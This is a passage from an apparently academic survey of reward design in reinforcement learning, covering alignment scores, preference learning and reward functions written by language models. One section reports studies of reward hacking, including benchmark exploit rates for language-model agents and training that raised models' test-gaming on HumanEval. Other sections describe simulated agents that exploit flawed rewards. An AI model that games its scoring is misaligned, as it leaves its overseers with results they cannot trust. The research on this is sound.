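They also tested whether the score helps people. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners worked with a small grid world in which an agent has to avoid hunger but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. They saw an expert's ranking of 12 runs and then had to choose, from two reward functions at a time, the one that fitted it better. Each participant did this with and without help:

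| Information given | Chose the reward that trained better agents | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| With the coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| With the coefficient and a plot of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

Without help, more than half the participants did no better than chance. They also took about twice as long as with the coefficient (661 seconds against 334), but that difference wasn't statistically significant and leaves out the time an expert would need to rank the runs. The conditions favoured the coefficient in one respect, because the "expert" ranking came from the same formula the study used to judge the trained agents, the number of steps without hunger. A real expert would rank the runs less consistently.

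*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder and more realistic follow-up study. Eleven practitioners had to set eight weights in the reward function of Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that should land between two flags. One of the paper's authors acted as the expert and chose the better run in each pair of video clips. All participants could see the returns their current weights gave both runs in each of 15 pairs. Six of them also saw the coefficient, which changed as they adjusted the weights.

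Agents trained with the rewards of these six landed on the pad in 63% of test runs, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the groups were tiny. Given the reported standard error of 20 points, one of the five rewards must have worked almost every time and the other four almost never. One more successful reward would have doubled the average. The participants with the coefficient also reported a workload about 30% lower, although they made only slightly fewer changes to their weights, an average of 44 compared with 50 for those without it.

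An older measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), compares two reward functions with each other instead of with a person's ranking. Gleave and colleagues introduced it in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2021). As Muslimani and colleagues describe it, EPIC gives a graded distance without training any agent, and potential-based shaping doesn't affect the result. But the user must already know that one of the two rewards is right. A researcher knows this when she tests a learned reward in a game with a known scoring rule, or when she adds hints to a task reward she already trusts. The manager of the office building has only the robot's table, and she can more easily rank a dozen deliveries than write a second table to check the first.

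## Revising a reward after watching the agent

Most designers write a first version of a reward function, train an agent, watch what it does, change a few numbers and train again. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 24 practitioners about the last reward function they had designed, and 22 had refined it by trial and error. Eighteen had judged their rewards by watching the finished agent. Only two had checked theirs by scoring example runs, although that doesn't require training an agent.

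After watching the delivery robot, its manager might revise the reward for two different reasons. Suppose the robot parks in front of the fire door between jobs, and she realises that she wants the door kept clear. She has learned something about the task, so the reward table needs a new line, whatever software trains the robot. Now suppose the robot still wanders after a day of training, and she raises the delivery reward from 20 to 100 because the robot then learns faster. She has learned something about the training software but nothing about the value of a delivery. She has also changed the task, however, because a robot with a larger delivery reward will risk more scrapes before it gives up and parks.

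Booth and colleagues, like Knox and colleagues, recommend writing down the task reward separately from the reward used for learning. The designer judges every agent by the task reward, and may tune the other as freely as she tunes the learning rate. The line about the fire door belongs in both rewards, while the 100 belongs only in the one used for learning.

### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Booth and colleagues call a reward function *overfit* if it beats an alternative under one algorithm or setting but loses to that alternative over a wider range of them. They tested for this in Hungry Thirsty, the grid world that Muslimani and colleagues later used to test their coefficient. The grid has food in one corner, water in another and walls in between. A run lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent moves, eats or drinks. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and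 a meal stops its hunger for one step. At every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and then it has to go back to the water. The true measure of success is the number of steps without hunger.

A reward function for this task has four numbers, one for each state the agent can be in: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, or neither. The true measure is [0, 0, 1, 1], in that order. Booth and colleagues let each number take nine values between −1 and 1 and removed the combinations that obviously reward staying at the water. They trained ten agents with each of the remaining 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by the true measure. Then they changed one setting, repeated the training and compared the two rankings. Other learning algorithms take longer to run, so they tested those with 107 functions written by people.

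| What changed | Reward functions | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| γ from 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| γ from 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| γ from 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate from 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, from PPO to A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Algorithm, five other pairs | 107 | −0.08 to 0.13 |

Most of the correlations are close to 0, so a reward's rank under one setting was a poor predictor of its rank under another. With the reward function [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], for example, agents averaged about 47 hunger-free steps per training run at γ = 0.8 and about 6 at γ = 0.99.

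The results for γ could have a cause other than overfitting. Changing γ can change which policy is best, as it did for the robot's two routes, so even a perfect learner might need a different reward. Changing the learning rate doesn't change which policy is best, so its correlation of 0.11 is clearer evidence of overfitting. Changing the algorithm doesn't either, but with only 107 functions, most of the correlations between algorithms are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The most striking individual differences also shrank when the trials were repeated. One function scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C in the first ten trials, but averaged about 139,000 and 15,000 in 30 new trials, which is still a large gap.

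Overfitting can also distort comparisons between algorithms. If a team tunes a reward until its own algorithm does well and then tests another algorithm on the same reward, the other algorithm may do worse because of the tuning.

### Thirty experts in a small grid

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people from four American research universities design rewards for the same task. All had studied or used reinforcement learning. Seventeen were PhD students, one was a postdoctoral researcher, and the rest were master's students and advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, and received a bonus if the resulting agent was among the ten best. The first 12 struggled with a 6-by-6 grid, so the other 18 got a 4-by-4 grid.

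To check a submitted reward function, the researchers computed its best policy and compared that policy's hunger-free steps with the most an agent could achieve. With food and water in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 functions passed, but only 14 passed with them in opposite corners. The other 16 participants (53%) had written a reward function whose best policy was wrong in at least one layout of a very small world. They could have avoided this by entering [0, 0, 1, 1], which every available algorithm could learn from, but 97% of the participants added hints.

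Many also discarded a better reward than the one they submitted. Of the 22 participants who had tried several functions and whose final choice was valid at least in the easy layout, 15 (68%) had made an earlier attempt that clearly beat the final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. This standard was fairly easy to meet, because each participant had tried about four functions, a better result under any one algorithm counted, and the required margin was only four hunger-free steps per run. But some differences were far larger. One participant gave up a function that averaged about 28 hunger-free steps under DDQN for one that averaged 0.2.

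Participants had to think aloud, so the study also shows how they chose their numbers. Most of them (83%) rated each situation by how good it is to be in. Being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, so it gets 1, being both is worst, so it gets −1, and the other two get values in between. Only 30% mentioned that the agent adds these numbers up over time. An agent that maximises the sum may prefer a mediocre situation it can stay in to an excellent one it has to leave. Booth and colleagues consider this mismatch the main cause of the invalid reward functions. They studied only one task, and most real work has no agreed measure like hunger-free steps to check a reward against.

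### Is it the reward or the training?

One participant submitted the reward values [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1]. The best policy under these values is to stand at the water and drink until the run ends, even though they look reasonable as a rating of situations.

A designer who watches an agent do this can't tell from the behaviour alone whether to change the reward or train for longer. The loophole check from Knox and colleagues' driving audit can tell her, by comparing the return of the bad run with that of a minimally corrected one. Here the smallest useful correction is one trip from the water to the food and back. If the food is nine steps away and the agent eats ten times, the average before it gets thirsty again, the trip takes 28 steps. The table compares this trip with 28 steps of drinking, and does the same for another participant's function, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], at two distances and without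 discounting.

| Reward function | Distance to the food | Keep drinking | Make the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1] | 9 steps | 8.4 | 3.7 |
| [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1] | 9 steps | 14 | 14.05 |
| [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1] | 3 steps | 8 | 11.35 |

In the top row, the bad run earns more than the corrected one, so the reward function is at fault and longer training won't help. The agent would need 17 meals to make the trip worthwhile. In the bottom row, the trip earns more. If an agent trained on that layout still stays at the water, the problem is more likely in the training than in the reward, and the designer should leave the reward unchanged.

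The middle row is almost a tie, assuming the agent reaches the food without getting thirsty. Over nine steps that happens only 39% of the time, so drinking is better on average. The same reward function is valid in one layout and invalid in another, as Booth and colleagues also found. The reward function's author had even remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water.

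### What repeated revision improves

Software can now run the whole loop. A language model writes several reward functions as code, the software trains an agent on each, and the model revises the code based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six published systems of this kind on simulated robots, mostly using five rounds of eight candidate rewards each.

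Extra rounds brought diminishing returns, probably because the revisions mostly adjusted weights rather than the reward's structure. In one experiment, the system wrote 16 candidate reward functions for each of ten robot-arm tasks, either all at once or over several rounds with feedback. The choice made little difference in seven tasks, but in the other three, which were harder, writing them all at once gave the worst results. The paper also reports tests of 30 refinements to the loop, such as keeping a longer history of attempts, of which only four clearly helped.

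The rewards also did not get closer to the ones supplied with the benchmarks. The paper measured this with EPIC, a distance between reward functions that ignores potential-based shaping. Across 40 combinations of system and robot-arm task, the distance fell significantly between the first round and the last in one case and rose in ten. A benchmark's reward is itself a hand-written proxy, so moving away from it isn't necessarily an error. But the search improved the agents' scores without recovering the benchmark's reward, as one would expect if it mainly found rewards that suited the training.

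Two of the paper's authors then watched videos of the trained agents. Of 67 policies for making a humanoid robot walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Two simple hand-written control programs, one that hops backwards and one that rocks in place, earned about as much. The benchmark's own reward was therefore open to reward hacking.

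Watching an agent won't reveal every problem either. In a task where a robot scratches a patient's itching arm, one policy scored well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. A viewer can't see that force in a video, so a designer who revises a reward after watching the robot should also log forces and speeds. Raters' opinions of whether an agent had done its task correlated well with the benchmark score for robot arms (0.78) but only weakly for care tasks (0.36) and humanoids (0.26), though the study had only two raters.

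### When a proxy cannot be hacked

A designer might hope to stop revising once her proxy reward is close enough to the true one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when this would be safe. They call two reward functions *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If J₁ belongs to the proxy and J₂ to the true reward, changing from π to π′ looks like an improvement but makes things worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, and a higher proxy return can never come with a lower true return.

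Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, while the owner prefers the reverse. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot cleans each room completely or not at all. A proxy can also be unhackable when it gives equal rewards to rooms of different value. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 point for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

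This safety disappears once the robot may act at random. Take the proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom, and compare two policies:

- The robot always cleans the attic and nothing else. The proxy return is 1 and the true return is 1.
- The robot always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the bedroom nine times in ten. The proxy return is 0.9 and the true return is 1.9.

The proxy ranks them in the wrong order. Skalse and colleagues prove in their main theorem that if the robot may use any policy, including random ones, every proxy is hackable in this way unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return.

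This is because expected return is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by the expected (discounted) number of times the policy takes that action there. If a policy gives every action some probability, small changes to those probabilities can shift these expected counts in any direction possible in the environment, and both returns change in proportion to the shift. Unless both returns increase fastest in exactly the same direction, some shift raises one and lowers the other.

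Potential-based shaping is safe because it leaves the order of all policies unchanged. Almost any other simplification of the reward can be hacked, even if the agent is restricted to policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy. But for a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

The definition is strict, because a single pair of policies ranked in the wrong order makes a proxy hackable, even if training never moves from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open when a hackable proxy is safe in practice, for instance when optimisation is limited. They suggest treating learned rewards as aids to training a policy rather than as specifications to optimise.

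### Stronger agents and flawed rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) published early experiments on how often agents learn to exploit a flaw in their reward. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks (road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game) and trained agents of increasing size on them. As agent size increased, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly, when the larger agents switched to a different kind of behaviour.

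In one traffic task, the agent controls a car that has to merge onto a busy motorway. The true aim is a short average journey time, but the proxy reward is average speed. Small agents merged and slowed the other cars a little. Larger agents stopped the car on the slip road, which kept the motorway traffic fast but left the car's passengers stuck. Suppose ten cars drive at 20 metres per second while the eleventh stands still. Their average speed is 18.2 metres per second. If the eleventh car merges and everybody drives at 17, the average falls to 17. The corrected run therefore earns a lower reward than the faulty one, which shows that the fault lies in the reward.

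Proxy rewards that measured the right attributes but weighted them wrongly did less damage than those that measured the wrong thing. As agents grew larger, the true reward fell under one of the four misweighted proxies and under four of the five others. Under another misweighted proxy, the proxy and true rewards rose together for a period before the true reward fell with longer training. A designer who watches the agent during such a period sees only improvement.

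Pan and colleagues chose the flaws themselves, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail. More capable agents also didn't always do worse. In the Atari game, one proxy rewarded the agent for keeping its plane alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger agents flew better and also earned more of the true reward, which was points.

### Reward hacking in language models

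Developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning. The reward often comes from a program that checks the model's answer, or from another model that grades it. Either can misjudge an answer, and the model being trained may learn to produce bad answers that earn a high reward.

Creative writing provides a harmless example. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that after a small model was trained on grades for its stories, its score for repeated phrases rose from 11.5 to 13.6 and stray symbols appeared mid-sentence. A different training scheme, which compared stories in pairs and introduced the grading criteria gradually, brought the repetition score down to 7.5.

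*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measures how often models that use software tools exploit a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. Rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and several other models had low but non-zero rates. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures don't describe the newest systems.

Comparisons between models from different companies can't show whether reinforcement learning causes the exploits, because, as *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out, the companies keep their training methods secret. Two related models from one developer make a better comparison. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, the version of V3 that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning. The survey calls this suggestive evidence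 about one family of models, and warns against pooling rates from different tests or inferring that larger models hack more.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It trained small open models in a coding environment built for studying reward hacking, then tested them on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. After being fine-tuned on example solutions and trained with reinforcement learning, all three models hacked more often on HumanEval, with the rate in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rising from 3% to 38%. The pattern was similar on a harder set of problems, but the rates were lower. The result shows that training can teach models a habit of hacking that carries over to new problems, but because the models were small and the environment was designed to make hacking possible, it doesn't show how common the habit is in commercial systems.

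*EvalSafetyGap* recommends checking whether the behaviour persists after somebody closes the loophole. A designer can use this check alongside the corrected-run test. If the model now solves the task properly, the repair was enough, but if it finds another flaw, there are probably more loopholes than she has listed.

### Designing across several environments

A designer often corrects a reward for one floor of the building and finds that the robot now misbehaves on another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) describes a method in which the designer writes a separate reward for each environment and software finds one that fits them all.

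The robot with a choice of two routes is an example. On the first floor both routes are open, and the manager wants the robot to take the long, safe one. Any scrape penalty c above 20 achieves this, and she picks 50. On the second floor the long route is closed, and she wants the robot to risk the short one rather than park. Any c below 30 achieves this, and she picks 10. Neither number works on both floors, because with 50 the robot parks on the second floor, and with 10 it takes the short route on the first.

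Ratner and colleagues treat each number as evidence about the true penalty, as in inverse reward design:

P(c | 50, 10) ∝ P(c) × P(50 | c, first floor) × P(10 | c, second floor)

A floor's factor is high when the behaviour she produced there would be good if the true penalty were c. If c were 10, the long route on the first floor would score 2 points less than the best choice. If c were 50, the short route on the second floor would score 4 points less. At c = 25 both routes are the best available, so values between 20 and 30 get the highest probability. The robot then plans with the average of the remaining candidates.

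Ratner and colleagues tested the method with 30 people on grid worlds and 60 on a simulated robot arm that had to keep clear of a person and a vase. Participants used sliders to set weights, either for one environment at a time or for all of them together. Working on one at a time took 51.4% less time on average, and the resulting rewards had 69.8% less *regret* in new environments. Regret is how much true reward the robot misses by following the designed reward instead of the true one. Participants also found working on one environment at a time much easier.

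Follow-up studies on grid worlds found smaller average gains, with 25.7% less time and 43.6% less regret. The method helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant types of terrain. With only two types the trade-offs were already easy, and with all five each environment was as hard as the whole problem. The time saving was clear with five environments but not with three, seven or nine. All participants were online workers who could see the path the robot was supposed to take. Real designers have to decide on the path themselves, so the studies measured only how well people translate known behaviour into numbers.

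The designer also has to choose the environments. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) has the software propose them. It keeps a set of candidate rewards that fit everything she has written so far, and looks for the environment where her next answer would narrow the set most. If the penalty c is between 20 and 30, a floor where the detour takes five extra steps is a good choice. With the same 0.2 chance of a scrape, the routes are equally good at c = 25, so her preferred route there rules out about half the range. Her answer would not narrow the set on a floor where every candidate leads to the same route.

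He and Dragan tried this on a simplified motorway task in which a car has to reach the left lane. With simulated designers, the proposed environments led to better rewards than random environments or ones with the densest traffic. One proposed environment was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward made the car crash. They then asked 14 robotics experts from their own university to revise rewards over four rounds. The rewards written with the software's proposals caused the fewest violations, such as collisions or leaving the road, in environments the experts hadn't seen. Some of the proposals that the experts rated as most revealing involved no violation at all. For example, the car narrowly missed another car, and a test that only counts collisions would not have caught this.

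The method requires a simulator and a large set of realistic environments, and it can only propose situations from that set. If no floor plan contains a vase, the robot won't encounter one until it is deployed. The method also has to plan a route for every candidate reward in every candidate environment. That was feasible for a simple car model, but He and Dragan say it would be intractable if each plan required a full round of reinforcement learning.

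Both methods also assume that some reward of the chosen form works in every environment. Suppose a third floor has the same chance of a scrape and a detour of only three extra steps, and the manager still wants the robot to use the short route. Then c must be below 15, but the first floor requires it to be above 20. No single penalty fits both floors, and asking her about more floors won't produce one. She may have been inconsistent, or the floors may differ in something the table leaves out, such as fresh paint on the first floor. If the floors do differ, she needs to add a line to the table for that difference.

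## Rewards learned from preferences or written by language models

The manager of the office building may not know how many minutes a scraped wall is worth, but she can say which of two deliveries she prefers. Software can work out the numbers from enough of these choices. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer trains the robot on a provisional reward, records some runs and shows them to a person in pairs. Software adjusts the reward to fit the person's choices, then the developer trains the robot on the new reward and repeats the process.

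### The price of a scrape

Suppose run A takes 5 minutes and leaves one scrape, while run B takes 8 minutes and leaves none. If the reward function subtracts 1 point for each minute and c points for each scrape, A returns −5 − c and B returns −8. If the manager prefers B, she would rather wait 3 more minutes than have a scraped wall, so c is above 3. If she prefers A, c is below 3. Either answer narrows the range of c but doesn't determine its exact value.

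Treating each answer as a strict limit is risky, since people misjudge close cases and change their minds. Most preference learning therefore uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives a probability for each answer:

P(B preferred to A) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d = G(B) − G(A)

The probability is one half if the two returns are equal, and it approaches 1 as B's lead grows. Here d is c − 3. The software searches for the weights that make the answers it has received most probable.

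Suppose the manager prefers B. In a second pair, she prefers a run with one scrape to a clean run that takes 10 minutes longer.

| Price of a scrape (c) | Probability of the first answer | Probability of both answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 88% | 87% |
| 6.5 | 97% | 94% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 50% |

With only the first answer, a higher value of c always fits better, so the software would raise c indefinitely. The second answer sets an upper limit, and the best fit is then 6.5 minutes, halfway between the two limits.

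Inconsistent answers are informative too. If the manager sees the first pair ten times and prefers B seven times, the best fit is c = 3.85, which gives B a probability of 0.7. But setting a minute at 1 point also fixed her assumed reliability. It implies that she picks the faster of two clean runs, one minute apart, 73% of the time. If she picks it only 55% of the time, a minute should weigh 0.2 points, and the same seven answers out of ten would make a scrape equivalent to about 7.2 minutes. Software that fits both weights together needs some comparisons that show how noisy her answers are.

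### Several rewards fit the same answers

The manager's two answers, taken strictly, are consistent with any value between 3 and 10 minutes. A reward is *partially identifiable* when the evidence rules out some possible rewards but leaves more than one.

Some of the remaining freedom is harmless. For example, multiplying every weight by ten or adding potential-based hints doesn't change the ranking of all runs from the same start.

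Other gaps do harm as soon as the robot works on a different floor from the one where the manager gave her answers. Suppose every scrape she saw happened in a doorway with a raised sill, and so came with a jolt. Her answers then determine only the combined penalty for the two, say 6.5 minutes. A reward that subtracts 6.5 for the scrape and nothing for the jolt fits her answers exactly as well as one that does the reverse. On a floor with wide doorways and many sills, the first reward lets the robot bump over every sill without penalty.

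Demonstrations leave similar gaps. In the earlier example with two routes, the manager might steer the robot along the long, safe one by remote control. That choice fits any scrape penalty above 20 steps, so it doesn't show whether the penalty is 25 or 40, although the two lead to different behaviour once the long route is closed. The choice even fits a reward of zero for everything, under which all routes are equally good.

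More comparisons can shrink the range if they separate things that usually occur together. The manager could compare a run that has a jolt and no scrape with one that has a scrape and no jolt, but somebody first has to produce or invent those runs.

### Reward code written by a language model

A designer can also describe the task in words and let a language model write the reward function as a program. The best-known early example is Eureka, from 2023. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* describes it as an evolutionary search in which GPT-4 wrote hundreds of candidate rewards for simulated robots. The search follows the loop of writing, training and revising introduced earlier. The language model starts from the task description and the simulator's source code, and the software scores every trained agent on a separate measure of success, such as how often it lifts a pot.

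Text2Reward gives the language model a compact description of the environment, and URDP uses a statistical optimiser to choose the weights.

The designer has to supply the measure of success, which serves as the task reward. The generated code mainly helps the agent learn. This suits tasks where success is easy to recognise but rare at first. It doesn't help the manager decide how much a scrape matters, because the measure of success must already include that decision.

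Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reward World Models*, counted how often generated rewards failed on 20 simulated tasks for robot hands:

| System | No useful learning signal | High reward without doing the task |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 21.2% | 10.4% |
| URDP | 12.6% | 4.7% |

Nearly a third of Eureka's rewards therefore failed in one way or the other. In one task, two hands had to lift a pot, and a model added the pot's upward speed to the reward. The speed fluctuated so much that the agent learned nothing. In another task, a reward for open scissors taught the agent to hold them slightly open and collect points at every step. The counts come from the developers of a competing system and cover only the two older systems.

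That competing system, CRWM, uses experiments to decide which terms a reward should contain. Yang and colleagues trained agents on 14 of the tasks under many different weightings and estimated which terms affected success. They gave the language model the resulting causal graph and told it to set every term without a path to success to zero. The average success rate on the other six tasks was 0.85, compared with 0.09 when the language model guessed the graph itself, so the gain came from the measured effects and not from the model's general knowledge. For a new task, CRWM removes the repeated rounds of revision, each of which took about an hour on eight data-centre GPUs, but it requires the earlier training runs and still produced 16 candidate rewards per task.

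Yang and colleagues also checked rewards without training an agent, much as Knox and colleagues did for cars. A person operated a real robot through 25 successful and 25 failed attempts at each of three tasks, and the researchers counted how often a reward function scored a success above a failure. Rewards from plain prompting ordered 54% of the pairs correctly on average, close to the 50% expected by chance, while CRWM's rewards ordered 96% correctly.

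### How much revision adds

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* looked more closely at why generated rewards go wrong. Its main tests used small grid worlds, where an agent may have to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a shaping reward and then revised it up to three times after short training runs. The table gives the average success rate over ten repetitions:

| Reward | DoorKey (8×8) | KeyCorridor | LavaGap |
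|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 2.3% | 11.7% | 64.4% |
| Model's first attempt | 58.3% | 31.2% | 38.2% |
| After revision | 97.6% | 86.7% | 54.4% |
| Written by hand | 100% | 29.2% | 63.1% |

In LavaGap, agents did best without any help from the model. In the other two tasks, revision seems to have made a large difference, and the faults in the first attempts were often easy to identify. One reward for DoorKey gave 0.02 points for every step forward. If reaching the goal is worth 1 point, an agent can earn as much by walking fifty steps in a circle. The agent did walk in circles, and its success rate was about 5%. In other cases, the model had confused the numbers that stand for the agent's actions.

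Further tests separated the effects of two parts of the model's instructions for revision, a general list of common mistakes and a diagnosis of the latest training run. When the model had neither, and saw only the success rate and average reward, revision reached 68.6% in DoorKey and 11.5% in KeyCorridor. With the list but no diagnosis, it reached 87.6% and 70.7%. The full method's results differed from these by too little to rule out chance.

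The list could just as well go into the first request, so the study gave three models the list and a complete description of the environment from the start, then compared their first attempts with their revised ones on both tasks. The confusion over action numbers disappeared. After correction for multiple tests, none of the six comparisons showed a significant gain from revision. Claude Opus 5 came closest, rising from 84.2% to 99.9% in KeyCorridor, but six of its ten repetitions were ties. With only ten repetitions each, the tests could easily have missed a real improvement. Still, the results show that a better first request can produce much of the improvement that had seemed to come from revision.

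Automatic diagnosis can also damage a good reward. The software warned of reward hacking whenever an agent earned a high reward but rarely succeeded. Simulated running has no yes-or-no test for success, so the recorded success rate was always zero and the warning appeared after every round. In response, the language model removed useful parts of the reward.

### Comparisons between imagined runs

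Ordinary RLHF needs recordings of bad runs as well as good ones, and nobody wants to record real car crashes or insulin overdoses to ask which is worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues published a method in September 2026 that needs no recordings. Their method, EARS (Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification), combines a language model with preference learning. For a task such as setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, it works like this:

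1. Two instances of a language model hold a structured conversation, one as a stakeholder and the other as a facilitator. They list objectives that people might have, drop those that the available data can't measure, and write a short program to measure each of the rest. These measurements, called *features*, might include the share of people who are critically ill and the strictness of the rules.
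2. The model estimates the lowest and highest total that each feature could reach over a run. A feature that lies between 0 and 1 at every step can total at most 192 in the pandemic task, which has 192 steps.
3. Software makes up runs by drawing a random total for each feature. An imagined run consists only of these totals, with no states or actions behind them.
4. The software picks a pair of imagined runs that differ in at most two features, choosing the pair on which the reward functions still in play disagree most.
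5. A labeller chooses the better run, and the software returns to step 3 for the next question.
6. When the questions are over, the software fits one weight per feature. The reward for a real step is the weighted sum of that step's features.

The manager's runs A and B could have come from step 3, since only their minutes and scrapes mattered. If her answers have narrowed the value of avoiding a scrape to between 3 and 10 minutes, step 4 would skip a question comparing a scrape with 2 minutes, because every value in that range gives the same answer.

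The tests used three simulators from the experiments by Pan and colleagues: pandemic rules, insulin doses and motorway traffic. Each had two "true" rewards for the method to recover. The score was the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which is 1 if the learned and true rewards rank 500 simulated runs identically. As a comparison, the researchers asked a language model to write the whole reward function. They gave it either a description that a careful person might write or a very detailed one that another model had written after reading the true reward's code. In the last column, a language model with the detailed description answered the questions in step 5.

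| True reward | Direct, ordinary description | Direct, detailed description | EARS, detailed description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic (illness, strictness, changes of rules) | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin (mainly health) | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin (mainly cost) | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic (speed and safe distances) | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Traffic (speed only) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

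The other pandemic reward adds a penalty for tightening the rules when few people are infected. EARS scored only 0.32 on it but still beat direct prompting.

More detail didn't reliably help direct prompting. A detailed description worked perfectly when the true reward was the average speed of all vehicles. For the insulin reward that concerns health, it scored 0.21, compared with 0.16 for no description, and a difference that small means little with three repetitions. One possible reason is that the description states how much insulin offsets one unit of glucose risk but doesn't give the curve that converts a blood reading into a risk. A designer can therefore weight every term correctly and still leave out how to calculate one of them.

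In a separate test, the researchers used the true reward itself to generate 2,000 noisy answers. EARS then scored between 0.71 and 0.94 on both pandemic rewards, both insulin rewards and the speed-only traffic reward. These scores are probably somewhat too high. The true rewards score real steps, not imagined totals, so the researchers had to fit a translation between the two, and they used the same 500 runs for fitting and scoring. The scores in the table don't have this problem.

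When the software drew its imagined runs from the simulator's raw measurements instead of the designed features, one insulin score fell from 0.74 to 0.44 and the other from 0.71 to 0.07. Many of the questions then concerned quantities unrelated to any objective.

No person answered the questions in these tests. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can sensibly judge imagined runs, many of which could never happen. They also didn't train agents on the learned rewards. Their 500 test runs came from agents training on the true reward, whereas an agent trained on the learned reward would look for runs whose learned reward is too high.

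### Starting from stated objectives

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, August 2026) proposes a more formal way to arrive at the same kind of weighted sum. It gives algorithms and proofs but no experiments. The designer lists objectives and asks why each one matters until she reaches things people want for their own sake. For a car, "avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time", and "avoid tolls" becomes "minimise cost". She then finds a measurable variable for each objective, such as the duration of the trip in seconds.

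The second stage removes duplicates. The designer draws a graph of which variables cause which others, and gives each variable a score that is higher the less she wants to include it, for instance because it is hard to measure. A variable counts as covered if the reward includes it, or if all its causes are covered. An algorithm then finds the set with the lowest total score that covers everything she cares about. If the repainting bill depends only on the number of scrapes and the robot's speed at impact, the reward can include those two and leave out the bill. This prevents the double counting that Knox and colleagues warned about.

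But a weighted sum of scrapes and speed may not match the bill, which could rise with the square of the speed. Replacing an effect with its causes can also go against the advice to reward outcomes rather than ways of achieving them. Penalising speed at impact is safe enough, but penalising speed in general would discourage fast driving even in an empty hall.

The third stage fits the weights to comparisons between made-up runs, as EARS does, but each question is meant to cut the remaining possibilities roughly in half. If a scrape is as bad as losing somewhere between 0 and 32 minutes, the first question compares one scrape with a loss of 16 minutes. After five answers, the range is 1 minute wide. The geometry is harder with several weights, but Shi and Knox show that the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of weights. The result is a region of weights that fit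 every answer, and a cautious robot could plan with that region instead of one point in it, as in inverse reward design.

Shi and Knox consider it an advantage that the answers can never contradict each other, because every question concerns something earlier answers left open. But this also means that mistakes go undetected. Suppose a scrape is really worth 12 minutes to the manager, but she mistakenly puts it above 16 on the first question. The software then asks only about values between 16 and 32. She answers every later question correctly, the range narrows toward 16, and nothing reveals the error. A Bradley–Terry fit, with a few repeated or overlapping questions, could recover from it.

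### What the designer still has to supply

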